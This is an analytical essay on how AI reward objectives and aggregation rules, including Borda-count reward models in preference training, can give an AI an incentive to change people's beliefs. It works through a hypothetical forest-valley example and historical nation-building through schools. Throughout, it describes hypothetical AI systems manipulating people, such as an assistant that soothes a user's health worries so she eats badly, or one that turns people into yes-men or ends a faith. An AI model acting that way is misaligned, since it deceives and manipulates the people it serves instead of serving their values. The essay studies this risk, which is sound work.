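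An influence incentive isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers they used for Bob in an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Diana hates the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she is energized. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would let it nudge Diana, or would at least hesitate to forbid it. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so the model doesn't capture whatever makes them different.

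### How a long horizon pays for the change

Bob's case suggests that influence is worthwhile for the AI if there is enough time to benefit from the results. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of problems. In these problems, the world has finitely many states, nothing happens by chance, and the person has only two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one after leaving it. The AI's total is again the sum of the scores that the person gives at the time.

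Let *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) be the long-run average score per step when the AI follows policy π from world state *s* and cognitive state θ. The AI starts at *s*₀ and θ₀, and the change takes it to *s*′ and θ′. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

*r̄*(π, *s*′, θ′) − max *r̄*(σ, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

for some positive number ε, where the maximum is over all policies σ that never cause the change, then the objective creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the AI can average more after the change than it ever could without it, then with enough time every best policy makes the change.

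The proof uses the fact that the change takes a fixed number of steps to produce, so the loss from producing it is also fixed. The gain afterward grows with every step, roughly as ε times the horizon, and eventually exceeds that loss. A larger loss therefore only means that the AI must plan further ahead before it has the incentive. An AI that planned for the next thousand years could still gain overall from ending a faith that people have held for a thousand years, even if doing so took decades and made everyone miserable.

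Outside these conditions, a longer horizon can weaken the incentive to influence people. Clickbait raises a user's score now and lowers their trust later, so it is worthwhile only over short horizons, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer ones. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the influenced person is delighted at first and a little less so at every step. Influencing this person is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. People who gave up a belief and slowly came to miss it would follow a similar pattern.

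A system's horizon can also be longer than it looks. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and engineers keep retraining its predictions on the sessions that follow. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy that planning over the whole session would have produced.

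### Current and final beliefs

So far the person has scored each step in the cognitive state they were in at the time. Over a horizon of *n* steps, this objective is

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from *t* = 0 to *n* − 1.

Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximize long-term clicks come close to having an incentive to change people, because each click depends on what the user is like at that moment.

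An AI could instead be scored by the person's final cognitive state, θₙ, so that the objective becomes

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₙ).

Final scoring is appealing because people often understand things better in hindsight, but it gives no weight to anyone's earlier judgment. The AI therefore has an incentive to convert Bob even when the horizon is a single step. Converting him horrifies the original Bob, but the new Bob looks back on the same step and gives it 100.

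Carroll and colleagues compare final scoring to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people read finished responses and pick the one they prefer. By the time they choose, a response may already have flattered or persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues concede that the comparison stretches the model somewhat, since it treats every fragment of text as a step that could change the reader's mind.

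They also describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. At least part of what the assistant changed is her belief about how dangerous fast food is, and she may like it no more than she did before.

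Even scoring by the beliefs people held at the start can create influence incentives, though of a less direct kind.

### A valley with a sacred forest

Each of these examples involves one person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a society, with θ standing for its combined preferences, but they don't develop the idea. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, had already built a decision process in which each state is a complete list of everyone's preferences. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) describes these preferences as evolving depending on which outcome the group's rule selects. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, work out when the rewards in such a process agree with utilitarianism. Klassen and colleagues come closest to stating the worry about groups, remarking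 in a single sentence that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy and that this could give an AI an incentive to manipulate people.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the incentive could arise for a group. A valley has 100 inhabitants and a forest, and in each period an AI either preserves the forest or clears it for farmland. Sixty people believe that their ancestors live among the trees. They score each period of preserving at 10 and each period of clearing at −10. The other 40 don't believe this, and they score preserving at 2 and clearing at 10. Anyone whose belief changes adopts the other group's scores. Beliefs stay the same unless the AI acts to change them.

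The AI maximizes the sum of everyone's scores over all periods, with each score based on the person's beliefs at the time. Such a sum is a common benchmark for an AI that acts for several people. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) uses one and notes that it also covers weighted sums, because the weights can be built into each person's scores.

Preserving the forest scores 60 × 10 + 40 × 2 = 680 a period. Clearing it scores 60 × (−10) + 40 × 10 = −200, so an AI that can't change anyone's beliefs preserves the forest.

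Now give the AI a campaign that takes two periods, scores 0 while it runs, and ends the belief in the ancestors. Afterward all 100 people score clearing at 10, for a total of 1,000 a period. Over a horizon of *n* periods, converting people and then clearing the forest beats preserving it when

1,000(*n* − 2) > 680*n*,

which means that *n* is above 6.25. With six periods, preserving wins by 4,080 to 4,000. With seven, the campaign wins by 5,000 to 4,760. The AI gives up 680 points in each of the two campaign periods, or 1,360 in all, and then gains 320 a period, so it needs five periods to earn the loss back.

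A shorter horizon or enough impatience removes the incentive. An AI that valued each period at 80% of the one before would never run the campaign, because a score of 1,000 delayed by two periods would be worth only 640 to it, less than the 680 available at once. At 90%, the delayed score would be worth 810, and the AI would run the campaign if its horizon were long enough.

Even if the believers hated the campaign and scored it −10 in both periods, the AI would still gain from it over a horizon of 11 periods or more. They couldn't object more strongly, because −10 is the lowest score on the scale. To remove the gain over 100 periods, each of them would have to score the campaign at about −250 a period. If the campaign worked only one time in ten, and the AI went back to preserving the forest whenever it failed, the AI would still gain over a horizon of 45 periods or more.

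When people score each period as it happens, clearing the forest while 60 of them still believe greatly lowers the AI's score. With final scoring, only their final beliefs count, so the AI can clear the forest at once and hold the campaign in the last two periods. The former believers would then score every earlier period of clearing at 10, including the periods when they mourned their ancestors.

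### Which belief the AI would spread

The AI could also run its campaign in the other direction. If the 40 unbelievers came to believe in the ancestors, all 100 people would score preserving the forest at 10, and the total would again be 1,000 a period. If this campaign also takes two periods and scores 0 during them, it too beats leaving beliefs alone when the horizon is seven periods or longer. At those horizons, every best policy changes people's beliefs, so there is an influence incentive, but spreading belief scores as well as spreading unbelief.

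The two campaigns do differ if beliefs change one person at a time. Each unbeliever who converts raises the total by 8, because their score for preserving goes from 2 to 10. Each believer who stops believing lowers the total by 8 at first, and it exceeds its starting value only after at least 45 of the 60 believers have stopped and the AI switches to clearing. A training process that improves an AI through small changes that must each raise the score would therefore tend to produce an AI that spreads the belief in this valley. An AI that could plan a whole campaign in advance would not have this tendency.

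A small change in the numbers breaks the tie. If believers score preserving the forest at 8 instead of 10, the best totals become:

| Who believes in the ancestors | Best total when believers score preserving at 10 | Best total when they score it at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 680 | 560 |
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 800 |

A campaign against the belief now becomes worthwhile at a horizon of five, while a campaign for it still needs seven, and whenever either is worthwhile, the AI gains more from the campaign against. This is true even though believers outnumber unbelievers and care more about which option the AI chooses, because once the AI can convert everyone, only the highest score it can get from a person under each belief matters. If unbelievers scored clearing at 8 and believers scored preserving at 10, the AI would have reason to spread the belief.

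The undated essay *Optimisation in manipulating humans* makes the same point in general terms. An AI told to satisfy human preferences, and able to change them, has an incentive to give people whichever preferences it can most easily score highly on. Shifting or stretching the scales changes which preferences those are. In the valley, subtracting 2 from both of the believers' scores doesn't change any comparison between preserving and clearing, so an AI that can't change beliefs would behave as before. But an AI that can change them would go from being indifferent between the two campaigns to favoring unbelief.

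Yet a difference of 2 points might mean very little. The believers' tradition may teach restraint, so they never give anything full marks. The AI would then have a reason to end their faith because of how they use the scale. If people could use any numbers they liked, the AI would instead have a reason to spread a faith whose members scored a preserved forest at 500. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), when a rule uses the size of people's scores, doubling someone's scores doubles their contribution.

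The essay considers using this sensitivity as a warning sign. If small changes to the scales alter what the AI wants people to value, the AI is probably shaping their values instead of learning them. But the essay acknowledges that this test would miss an AI that turned people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests. In the valley, 100 yes-men would score 1,000 a period whether or not the forest stood, and this result hardly depends on the scales.

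### Values that an AI can't be seen to serve

The believers in the valley can walk into the forest and see that the trees are still there, so a score of 10 for preserving it is plausible. A mother who wants her dead son's soul to reach heaven has no way to check whether it has. She may be grateful if the AI arranges for prayers and looks after the grave, but still give less than a full score because she can't be sure that what she wants most has happened.

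If the best score the AI can get from her is 8, she is in the position of the believers in the second version of the valley. Without her belief, she would want other things, perhaps better roads or a warmer house, which the AI could provide where she could see them, and it would score 10. Caring deeply about her son's soul doesn't protect her belief, because even if she cares about it more than everything else together, the AI still loses 2 points for as long as she has the worry. Values of this kind therefore bias the AI toward unbelief, even if its designers have no view about religion.

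The tilt depends on the scores believers would give, and it could go the other way. A mother who is certain that her son is in heaven may be at peace and give the AI a 10. The devout Christian who replied to Miller, who cares mainly about how she lives on earth, might do the same. Losing the belief might leave the mother worse off, since she would then think that her son no longer exists. If that lowered her score to 5, the AI would score higher by leaving her faith alone.

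The AI might do even better by easing her doubts. If it told her often and confidently that her son was saved, she might stop worrying and score it at 10. Persuading her of something she already hopes for would probably take less effort than ending her faith.

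## How the aggregation rule decides whose beliefs are worth changing

The AI in the valley adds up everyone's scores, in line with Harsanyi's theorem. If it instead combined them by veto, by vote or by the worst-off person's score, it would gain from changing different people's beliefs.

### Adding up scores, one convert at a time

If *b* of the 100 inhabitants believe their ancestors live in the forest, preserving the forest scores 10*b* + 2(100 − *b*) = 200 + 8*b* per period, and clearing it scores −10*b* + 10(100 − *b*) = 1,000 − 20*b*.

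| Believers | Preserving | Clearing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | −1,000 | Preserve |
| 60 | 680 | −200 | Preserve |
| 40 | 520 | 200 | Preserve |
| 29 | 432 | 420 | Preserve |
| 28 | 424 | 440 | Clear |
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | Clear |

An AI that changes one person's mind at a time, and keeps only the changes that raise its score, will spread the belief if it starts with 60 believers. If it starts with 28, it will instead persuade believers to give up the belief, because each one who does adds 20 to the score.

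An AI of this kind spreads whichever belief supports its current choice. With 60 believers, that is the majority's belief. With 40 believers, preserving the forest still wins by 520 to 200, because a believer loses 20 points if it goes and an unbeliever loses only 8 if it stays. The AI would then convert the majority to the minority's view.

An AI that plans further ahead may change beliefs in the opposite direction. In the version of the valley where believers score preserving at 8, the step-by-step AI would spread the belief and end up with a total of 800, although ending the belief would bring 1,000. An AI that planned ahead would reach 1,000. So would one that could change dozens of minds with one message, because it could skip the lower totals in between.

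### A veto makes the last holdout valuable

Suppose the AI may clear the forest only if nobody scores clearing below zero. Its own score is still the sum. One remaining believer blocks the clearing and leaves the AI with 208 points a period. If that person stops believing, the AI gets 1,000, so the last conversion is worth 792 points, compared with 20 when nobody has a veto.

The veto also makes a campaign against the belief much riskier. Suppose the campaign has a 99% chance of working on each of the 60 believers, independently. Without a veto, the AI could expect about 988 points a period afterward. With a veto, the chance that nobody holds out is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and the expected score is about 643, which is less than the 680 it had at the start. The AI would do better to leave the believers alone, unless it could keep working on any who still held the belief.

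The AI would do even better by spreading the belief. Unbelievers give a preserved forest a score of 2, so they never veto it, and one unbeliever who can't be persuaded lowers the AI's score by only 8 points. Before the veto was added, ending the belief and spreading it were equally good for the AI. The veto gives the AI an incentive to favor the belief of the people who would use the veto.

Economists studying persuasion have found a similar focus on the hardest people to convince. In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) consider a sender who designs evidence for a group of voters, all of whom must approve a project. If the project is either good for all the voters or bad for all of them, the sender does exactly as well as if only the most demanding voter had to approve. When the voters' interests overlap only partly and each sees evidence about her own interest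 alone, the sender gives the most demanding voters the most accurate evidence. Sometimes the sender benefits from letting them learn the whole truth, because their approval then persuades the more lenient voters to approve too.

In this model, holdouts attract attention and so get better information. This depends on voters knowing how the sender designed the evidence and drawing correct conclusions from it. The last believer in the valley lacks this protection because no experiment can show where the ancestors are. An AI could also wear a person down without presenting any evidence.

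Removing the veto doesn't make the group safer. Bardhi and Guo find that if approval needs less than unanimity, a sender who can base each voter's evidence on everyone's interests gets the project approved every time. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading voters*, show that a politician can design a public experiment so that different results persuade different winning coalitions. Under simple majority rule, this can leave a majority of voters worse off than if the politician had no influence. Alonso and Câmara also give conditions under which most voters would prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule. A veto can protect the group while concentrating the pressure on a few members.

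### Raising the lowest score

Another rule ranks each option by the lowest score anyone gives it. Preserving the forest then gets 2, from the unbelievers, and clearing it gets −10, from the believers. The AI therefore preserves the forest, which would score higher if not for the 40 unbelievers.

The AI can raise this to 10 by converting everybody in either direction. It would have to persuade 40 people to spread the belief and 60 to end it, so the unbelievers are the likelier targets. The same two-period campaign pays off when 10(*n* − 2) > 2*n*, which is true from three periods onward, compared with seven under the sum. The rule is meant to help the people who are doing worst, and changing what they believe is one way to raise their score.

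If an AI ranks situations only by their lowest score, converting people one at a time brings no gain until the last person converts. Designers can change this by adding a tie-breaking rule. When two situations have the same lowest score, the AI compares the next lowest, and so on. Each conversion then counts as an improvement, and losing a believer counts as a setback.

### Majority rule

With 60 believers, a majority wants to preserve the forest. An AI scored only on carrying out the majority's choice gets a full score for preserving it, and would get the same score with 100 believers. It gains nothing from converting anyone, so it has no influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

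That changes if the designers score the AI on how many people get their first choice. Its score is now 60 and could be 100. A two-period campaign raises its total score over *n* periods when 100(*n* − 2) > 60*n*, which is true from six periods onward. Each convert to the belief adds 1, and each believer lost subtracts 1 until believers are no longer the majority. This rule favors the majority's beliefs, so with 40 believers, an AI that counts first choices would clear the forest and spread unbelief, whereas an AI that adds up scores would preserve the forest and spread the belief.

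Someone with aims of their own would use majority rule differently. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models a ruling elite that wants one of two policies in each period but doesn't know which it will want next. It needs half the public behind a policy to enact it, and moving opinion twice as far takes more than twice the resources. He proves that the elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split, never toward consensus, because an evenly split public is the easiest to tip either way. In the valley, an AI working for such an elite might talk 10 of the 60 believers out of their belief and then stop.

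Cheaper persuasion, including persuasion by AI, makes these moves larger. If two opposed elites take turns in power, each also has a reason to push opinion so far to one side that its rival would find it too expensive to bring back. This can make the public more cohesive, but in Kunievsky's simulations the strategy fails when persuasion is very cheap, because the rival can then move opinion back from any position, and opinion drifts back to an even split. The model therefore conflicts with the idea that anyone who needs people's agreement benefits from making them alike.

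### Voting cycles

Majority voting can also fail to produce a choice for the AI to carry out. Suppose three people vote and the valley has a third option, logging half of the forest.

- Dalia believes that her ancestors live among the trees and wants to keep as many trees as possible. She ranks preserving first, then logging half, then clearing.
- Emil wants farmland and some firewood. He ranks logging half first, then clearing, then preserving.
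- Farah wants farmland. She believes that the ancestors would move on if the forest were gone, but that logging half of it would trap them in a ruined home. She ranks clearing first, then preserving, then logging half.

Preserving beats logging half by two votes to one, logging half beats clearing, and clearing beats preserving. Whatever the AI does, two of the three people would rather it did something else. This is a *voting cycle*, also known as Condorcet's paradox.

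In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a condition that rules out cycles, and Kenneth Arrow later developed it. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be ordered from left to right so that each person has a favorite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. If the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favorite then beats every other option. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) explains that against any option to its left, this favorite wins the votes of the middle voter, everyone in the right half, and anyone else nearer to it. The same reasoning applies to options on its right.

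Dalia's and Emil's rankings fit an order from no logging to full logging, but Farah's doesn't, because she likes the middle option, logging half, least. If she came to think that the ancestors could live in the half left standing, she would rank logging half second, and logging half would beat both other options. Nobody's first choice would have changed, including Farah's, which is to clear the forest.

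The AI could break the cycle equally well by changing Dalia or Emil, and the outcome depends on which of them it picks.

| Whose view of their two lower options changes | Option that then beats the others |
|---|---|
| Dalia | Clear the forest |
| Emil | Preserve the forest |
| Farah | Log half |

An AI rewarded for finding a majority winner would earn the same reward for any of the three results. But if it had even a slight preference among them, it could get the result it wanted with one small change to a person's second choice.

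It isn't clear how often such cycles occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) models people's preferences over a language model's answers as random draws. Under this assumption, any three answers have at least a fixed chance of forming a cycle, so at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But real preferences aren't random, and several political scientists have argued that cycles are rare in practice.

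### What deliberation does to disagreement

People can also move toward single-peaked preferences by talking to one another. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question panels of experts and policymakers, and then answer the original questions again. Trained moderators try not to steer them toward any option or toward consensus.

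The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, an airport in New Haven and the future of the monarchy in Australia and Britain, with between 132 and 343 participants each. For each issue, List and colleagues found the ordering of the options on which the largest share of participants had single-peaked rankings. This share rose by an average of 10 percentage points during a poll. On whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue, it rose from 52% to 80%.

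The increase came entirely from ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, where it averaged 13 points. On the three most prominent issues, the average change was slightly negative. Participants who knew more about the subject at the end of the weekend moved by 15 points on average, compared with 5 points for those who knew less.

Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In one of the Texas polls, 69% of those with a first choice initially wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterward 29% did, while 51% preferred energy conservation and the rest chose one of two other options. Yet the share with single-peaked preferences rose from 41% to 56%. List and colleagues suggest that participants learned how the options compared, for example that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is somewhere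 in between. They could then disagree about which point on a shared scale was best.

Most of the change seems to come from the discussion itself. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax revenue first. Each half's preferences on tax revenue became more single-peaked mostly or entirely around the time it discussed tax revenue.

So people's views can become easier to combine without anyone having wronged them. The participants heard several sides, learned facts they could check, and remained free to disagree about what to do. The organizers also had nothing to gain from any particular change in anyone's ranking, whereas an AI whose score depends on the vote does. *DeliberationBench (2026)* uses deliberative polling as a benign standard for judging the influence of language models. The effect would probably be weak in the valley, though,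 because people have usually thought about their ancestors for a long time, as they had about the monarchy, and there are few facts about where spirits live to put in a briefing book.

In the computer simulations of *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), deliberation tended to create cycles rather than remove them when participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions.

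People may also agree in a group without changing their minds. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025), 216 people in groups of three decided how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to give to a refugee organization. Some groups had to agree unanimously, while others used the median of their votes. In groups made up of selfish people, members kept an average of 9.0 points out of 10 when deciding alone, voted to keep 7.2 as a group, and kept 8.6 when they decided alone again. The voting rule made little difference overall, and 29 of the 37 groups that used the median voted unanimously anyway. An AI that needed people's agreement only on the day of the vote might not have to change their beliefs for longer than that.

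### The rule inside preference training

Developers of chatbots often apply an aggregation rule without choosing one. They use raters' choices between pairs of answers to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer *a* a score *u*(*a*) so that the probability of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is as close as possible to

e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

Developers train the chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways that aren't included in the reward model's input, the model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

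*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) restates this result for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training has sparse data, so it only approximates the rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that developers can reweight the comparisons so that the outcome respects unanimous and majority preferences.

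To see whose beliefs would be worth changing under a Borda count, suppose that all 60 believers in the valley rank the options as Dalia does and all 40 unbelievers rank them as Emil does.

| Option | Preferred to preserving | Preferred to logging half | Preferred to clearing | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Log half | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clear | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

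Under the Borda count, logging half the forest wins, even though 60 out of 100 people prefer preserving the forest to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known failures. The Borda count can reject an option that would beat each of the others in a one-on-one vote.

Each believer who came to think like Emil would raise the winning option's Borda count by half a percentage point, and each unbeliever who came to think like Dalia would lower it by the same amount. An AI that worked step by step to raise the count of its best option would therefore erode the majority's belief, while one that counted first choices would spread that belief among the same 100 people. Preserving the forest would lead under the Borda count only if at least 67 of them were believers.

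The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's score for an answer with the answer's place in that person's ranking. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so it learns not to mention the grants, even though the few who need them lose far more than the others gain. In the valley, a person who half believes in the ancestors counts as much as one whose whole life revolves around them. The half-believer is presumably easier to persuade, so the AI would change casual believers' minds first and leave the devout alone only as long as they were hard to persuade.

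Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring answers that are broadly acceptable over those that divide people. Under this rule, an AI can raise the leading compromise's score most by changing the beliefs of people who rank it last, because moving it from third place to first in one person's ranking adds twice as many points as moving it from second to first.

The outcome also depends on options that are nobody's first choice. If clearing the forest weren't on the list, preserving it would win by 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores similarly, so an AI that writes its own list of options might get a better result without changing anyone's mind. The believers could also exploit the rule by all claiming to like logging half even less than clearing. The count for logging half would then fall to 40%, and preserving would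 win. An AI could produce the same result by teaching them Farah's belief that a half-logged forest traps the dead.

Other training methods amount to other aggregation rules. Some developers first reduce the raters' judgments of each pair of answers to a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that this yields the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Preserving already wins both of its votes here, so converting more people to the belief would not raise its score.

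This can give a chatbot an incentive to change people's beliefs when developers keep collecting comparisons from people who have talked to the chatbot and keep training it on the results. There is no such incentive while the reward model stays fixed, because the raters have already made their comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose addressing hidden disagreement by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Developers can then train the chatbot on the low end of the range to avoid answers that some raters would strongly reject. They tested this on data in which some raters judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model that used the low end of the range did so for 13%, and was almost as good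 at recognizing helpful answers. But a chatbot trained this way would lose points for any answer that divided its raters, so with continued retraining it would have more to gain from getting them to agree.

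## States that made their populations more alike

Governments have also found people easier to rule together when they are alike, and since the nineteenth century they have relied mainly on schools to make their populations more alike. In *Nation-Building and Education* (2021), the economists Alesina, Giuliano and Reich model who gains from this, and when.

### What a ruler gains from similar subjects

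In the model, people's ideal policies lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The line stands for language and culture as well as politics, and people who are close together on it also live close together. The government sits at one point on the line, and a person at distance *d* from it has utility

*u* = *g*(1 − *ad*) + *y* − *r*,

where *g* is the value of a government that suits the person perfectly, *a* is how much distance spoils it, *y* is income and *r* is taxes. Being different from the government therefore costs a person *gad*.

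A government can homogenize the population by spending on schools, which lowers *a*, how much people mind their distance from the government, to (1 − *λ*)*a*. At *λ* = 0 nothing changes, and at *λ* = 1 people don't mind the distance at all. This change could resemble what philosophers call adaptive preferences, or it could come from teaching people the language in which the government provides its services. In either case, people's positions on the line stay the same. Schooling costs each person *C*(*λ*), which rises ever more steeply with *λ*, and its effects last.

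A ruler in the middle of the line chooses *λ* in the first of two periods. With probability *p*, democracy replaces him in the second period. Voters then decide whether to stay together or split into two equal countries, where to put each government, and how much further to homogenize. Each government has a fixed cost *k*, so splitting doubles each person's share.

A voter at distance *d* wants schooling to increase until the benefit of a little more equals its cost, which happens when *gad* = *C*′(*λ*). In a single country with a central government, the median distance is 1/4, so the majority chooses the *λ* at which *ga*/4 = *C*′(*λ*). After a split, the median distance is 1/8, so the majority chooses a lower level, *λ*ₛ, at which *ga*/8 = *C*′(*λ*ₛ).

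The ruler already has his ideal government, so homogenizing gains him nothing while he stays in power. His worry is a split, which would put him on the border between the new countries, as far from a government as anyone. There is a level *λ*\* at which the majority would rather keep one country, with its government where the ruler wants it. If *λ*\* is at least what voters in a single country would choose for themselves, he homogenizes when

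*C*(*λ*\*) < *p*[(1 − *λ*ₛ)*ga*/4 + *k* + *C*(*λ*ₛ)].

The left side is what the schooling costs him, and the bracket is what he would lose in a split.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *g* = 12, *a* = 1, *k* = 0.4 and *C*(*λ*) = *λ*²/(1 − *λ*). If the ruler does nothing, a democracy splits and chooses *λ*ₛ = 0.37. To prevent the split, he has to reach *λ*\* = 0.60, which costs 0.92. A split would leave him worse off by 2.51: 1.90 from distance, 0.40 from extra taxes for government and 0.21 from the voters' own schooling. He therefore homogenizes if the chance of democracy is above 0.92/2.51, or about 37%. A secure ruler would choose 0. The threatened ruler's 0.60 is also higher than the 0.37 that voters choose when they split and the 0.50 they would want in a single country.

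The ruler may also want to avoid being overthrown. If people are able to overthrow him, schooling that makes them mind his government less can persuade them not to try.

But people who resemble one another may find it easier to organize a revolt. When Alesina and colleagues add this to the model, a ruler who faces little threat may do best by deepening differences, a policy of divide and rule. Colonial rulers had even less reason to homogenize their populations, because they could go home if they lost power. Britain made schooling compulsory from 1870, but its colony Trinidad did not do so until 1921 (Giuliano, Reich and Riboni, 2022, *What Motivates Leaders to Invest in Nation-Building?*).

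In the model, a government can also choose between a method that burdens everyone equally and one that burdens people more the further they are from the government, such as repressing minority cultures. Even if the total burden is the same, a ruler at the center strictly prefers the second method, because the burden falls on other people. He may also homogenize more when that method is available.

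### Schools and the fear of democracy

In France, only about one person in eight spoke French at the time of the Revolution, and the old monarchy had done little to change this. The first serious attempt at mass schooling came in 1833, after a major rebellion, and the most intense reforms followed the founding of the Third Republic in 1870. The state also banned religious instruction in Flemish in 1890 and sermons in Breton in 1902.

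When northern elites unified Italy, at most a tenth of the population spoke what became Italian. Michele Coppino, who wrote the compulsory schooling law of 1877, wanted primary education to leave the masses content with their position in society. In England, Parliament gave the vote to part of the urban working class in 1867 and passed a national education act three years later. Robert Lowe, later Home Secretary, called educating the new voters "a question of self preservation."

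Alesina and colleagues argue that state schooling was widely unpopular, which counts against reading these reforms as concessions to people who wanted schools. When a royal commission asked English parishes what had caused the riots of 1830 and 1831, none of the 526 that replied mentioned a demand for education.

Politicians' speeches show what some reformers wanted, but three countries are too few to establish a general pattern, so the working paper also examines 172 countries from 1925 to 2004, using 977 ten-year averages. The published article extends the period to 2014. The working paper counts a reform whenever primary enrollment per head grew by more than 20% in a decade, which happened in about 26% of cases. In a fully autocratic country, a rise of one standard deviation in revolutions and attempted revolutions was associated with a probability of reform about 8 percentage points higher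 in the following decade. Controlling for wars, government revenue and income barely changed this estimate.

The result for government crises is in the same direction but isn't statistically significant at the 20% threshold. Alesina and colleagues find a stronger relationship for school laws in 14 European countries, but only 4% of that sample was under autocratic rule, so that finding is based on very few cases.

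Enrollment also measures only how many children went to school, not what they learned or whether they became more alike, and unrest may have led to schooling for reasons unrelated to shaping preferences. Giuliano and colleagues cite work by Agustina Paglayan, who found that compulsory schooling laws came an average of 52 years before democracy in more than 30 countries in Europe and Latin America. That order fits the model, but 52 years is a long time for a ruler to plan ahead, and schooling may itself have helped bring about democracy.

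There is better evidence that schools can change people. France's law of 1833 required schools in municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants, so Guillaume Blanc and Masahiro Kubo could compare places just above and just below that size. *Nation Building and AI* (Fouka and Reich, 2024) reports that Blanc and Kubo found the law made language considerably more uniform and affected national identity into the second half of the twentieth century. In China, students at Peking University who had used new textbooks at school trusted officials more and were more skeptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

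Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that mass armies gave states another reason, besides fear of democracy, to homogenize their populations, because conscripts had to be willing to fight. *Nation Building* (Alesina and Reich, 2015) lists other means besides schooling, including bans on local cultures and even genocide.

### Canada's residential schools

For more than a century, Canada's government and churches ran boarding schools meant to separate Indigenous children from their families' languages, customs and religions. At least 150,000 children attended them. The fullest official account, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), calls the wider policy "cultural genocide."

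Officials stated their aims openly. In 1879 Nicholas Davin, whose report shaped the system, recommended that churches run the schools because he thought it wrong to take away the children's faith without supplying a better one. Duncan Campbell Scott, a senior official in the Department of Indian Affairs, wrote in 1909 that the schools should replace "aboriginal concepts" of conduct and morals with Christian ideals. In 1920 he told a parliamentary committee that the policy would continue until every Indian in Canada had been "absorbed into the body politic."

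The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada concludes that the government wanted to shed its legal and financial obligations to Indigenous peoples and gain control of their land. If all Indigenous people had been assimilated, there would have been no reserves, treaties or Indigenous rights left to honor. The government stood to gain because people who no longer regarded themselves as distinct nations would no longer make claims as nations. It also had some security concerns, and one official remarked that tribes would be unlikely to cause serious trouble while it held their children. But its motive differed from the one in the economic model, because it wasn't preparing for a democracy in which these peoples would outvote it.

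Canada's Parliament outlawed ceremonies such as the Potlatch of the west coast and the Thirst Dance, or Sun Dance, of the prairies, and officials confiscated sacred objects. From 1894, officials could commit children to residential schools if they judged the parents unfit or unwilling to educate them, and from 1920 the government could compel any First Nations child to attend. Teachers punished children for speaking their own languages. One principal in Alberta warned pupils that he would strap them if they went to a Sun Dance during the summer. Principals also arranged marriages between former pupils to keep them from returning to their old ways.

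The government tried to do all this cheaply. In 1937 it paid $180 a year per pupil, while the Manitoba School for the Deaf spent $642. Pupils worked to keep the schools running, often went hungry, and lived in crowded and badly ventilated buildings where tuberculosis spread.

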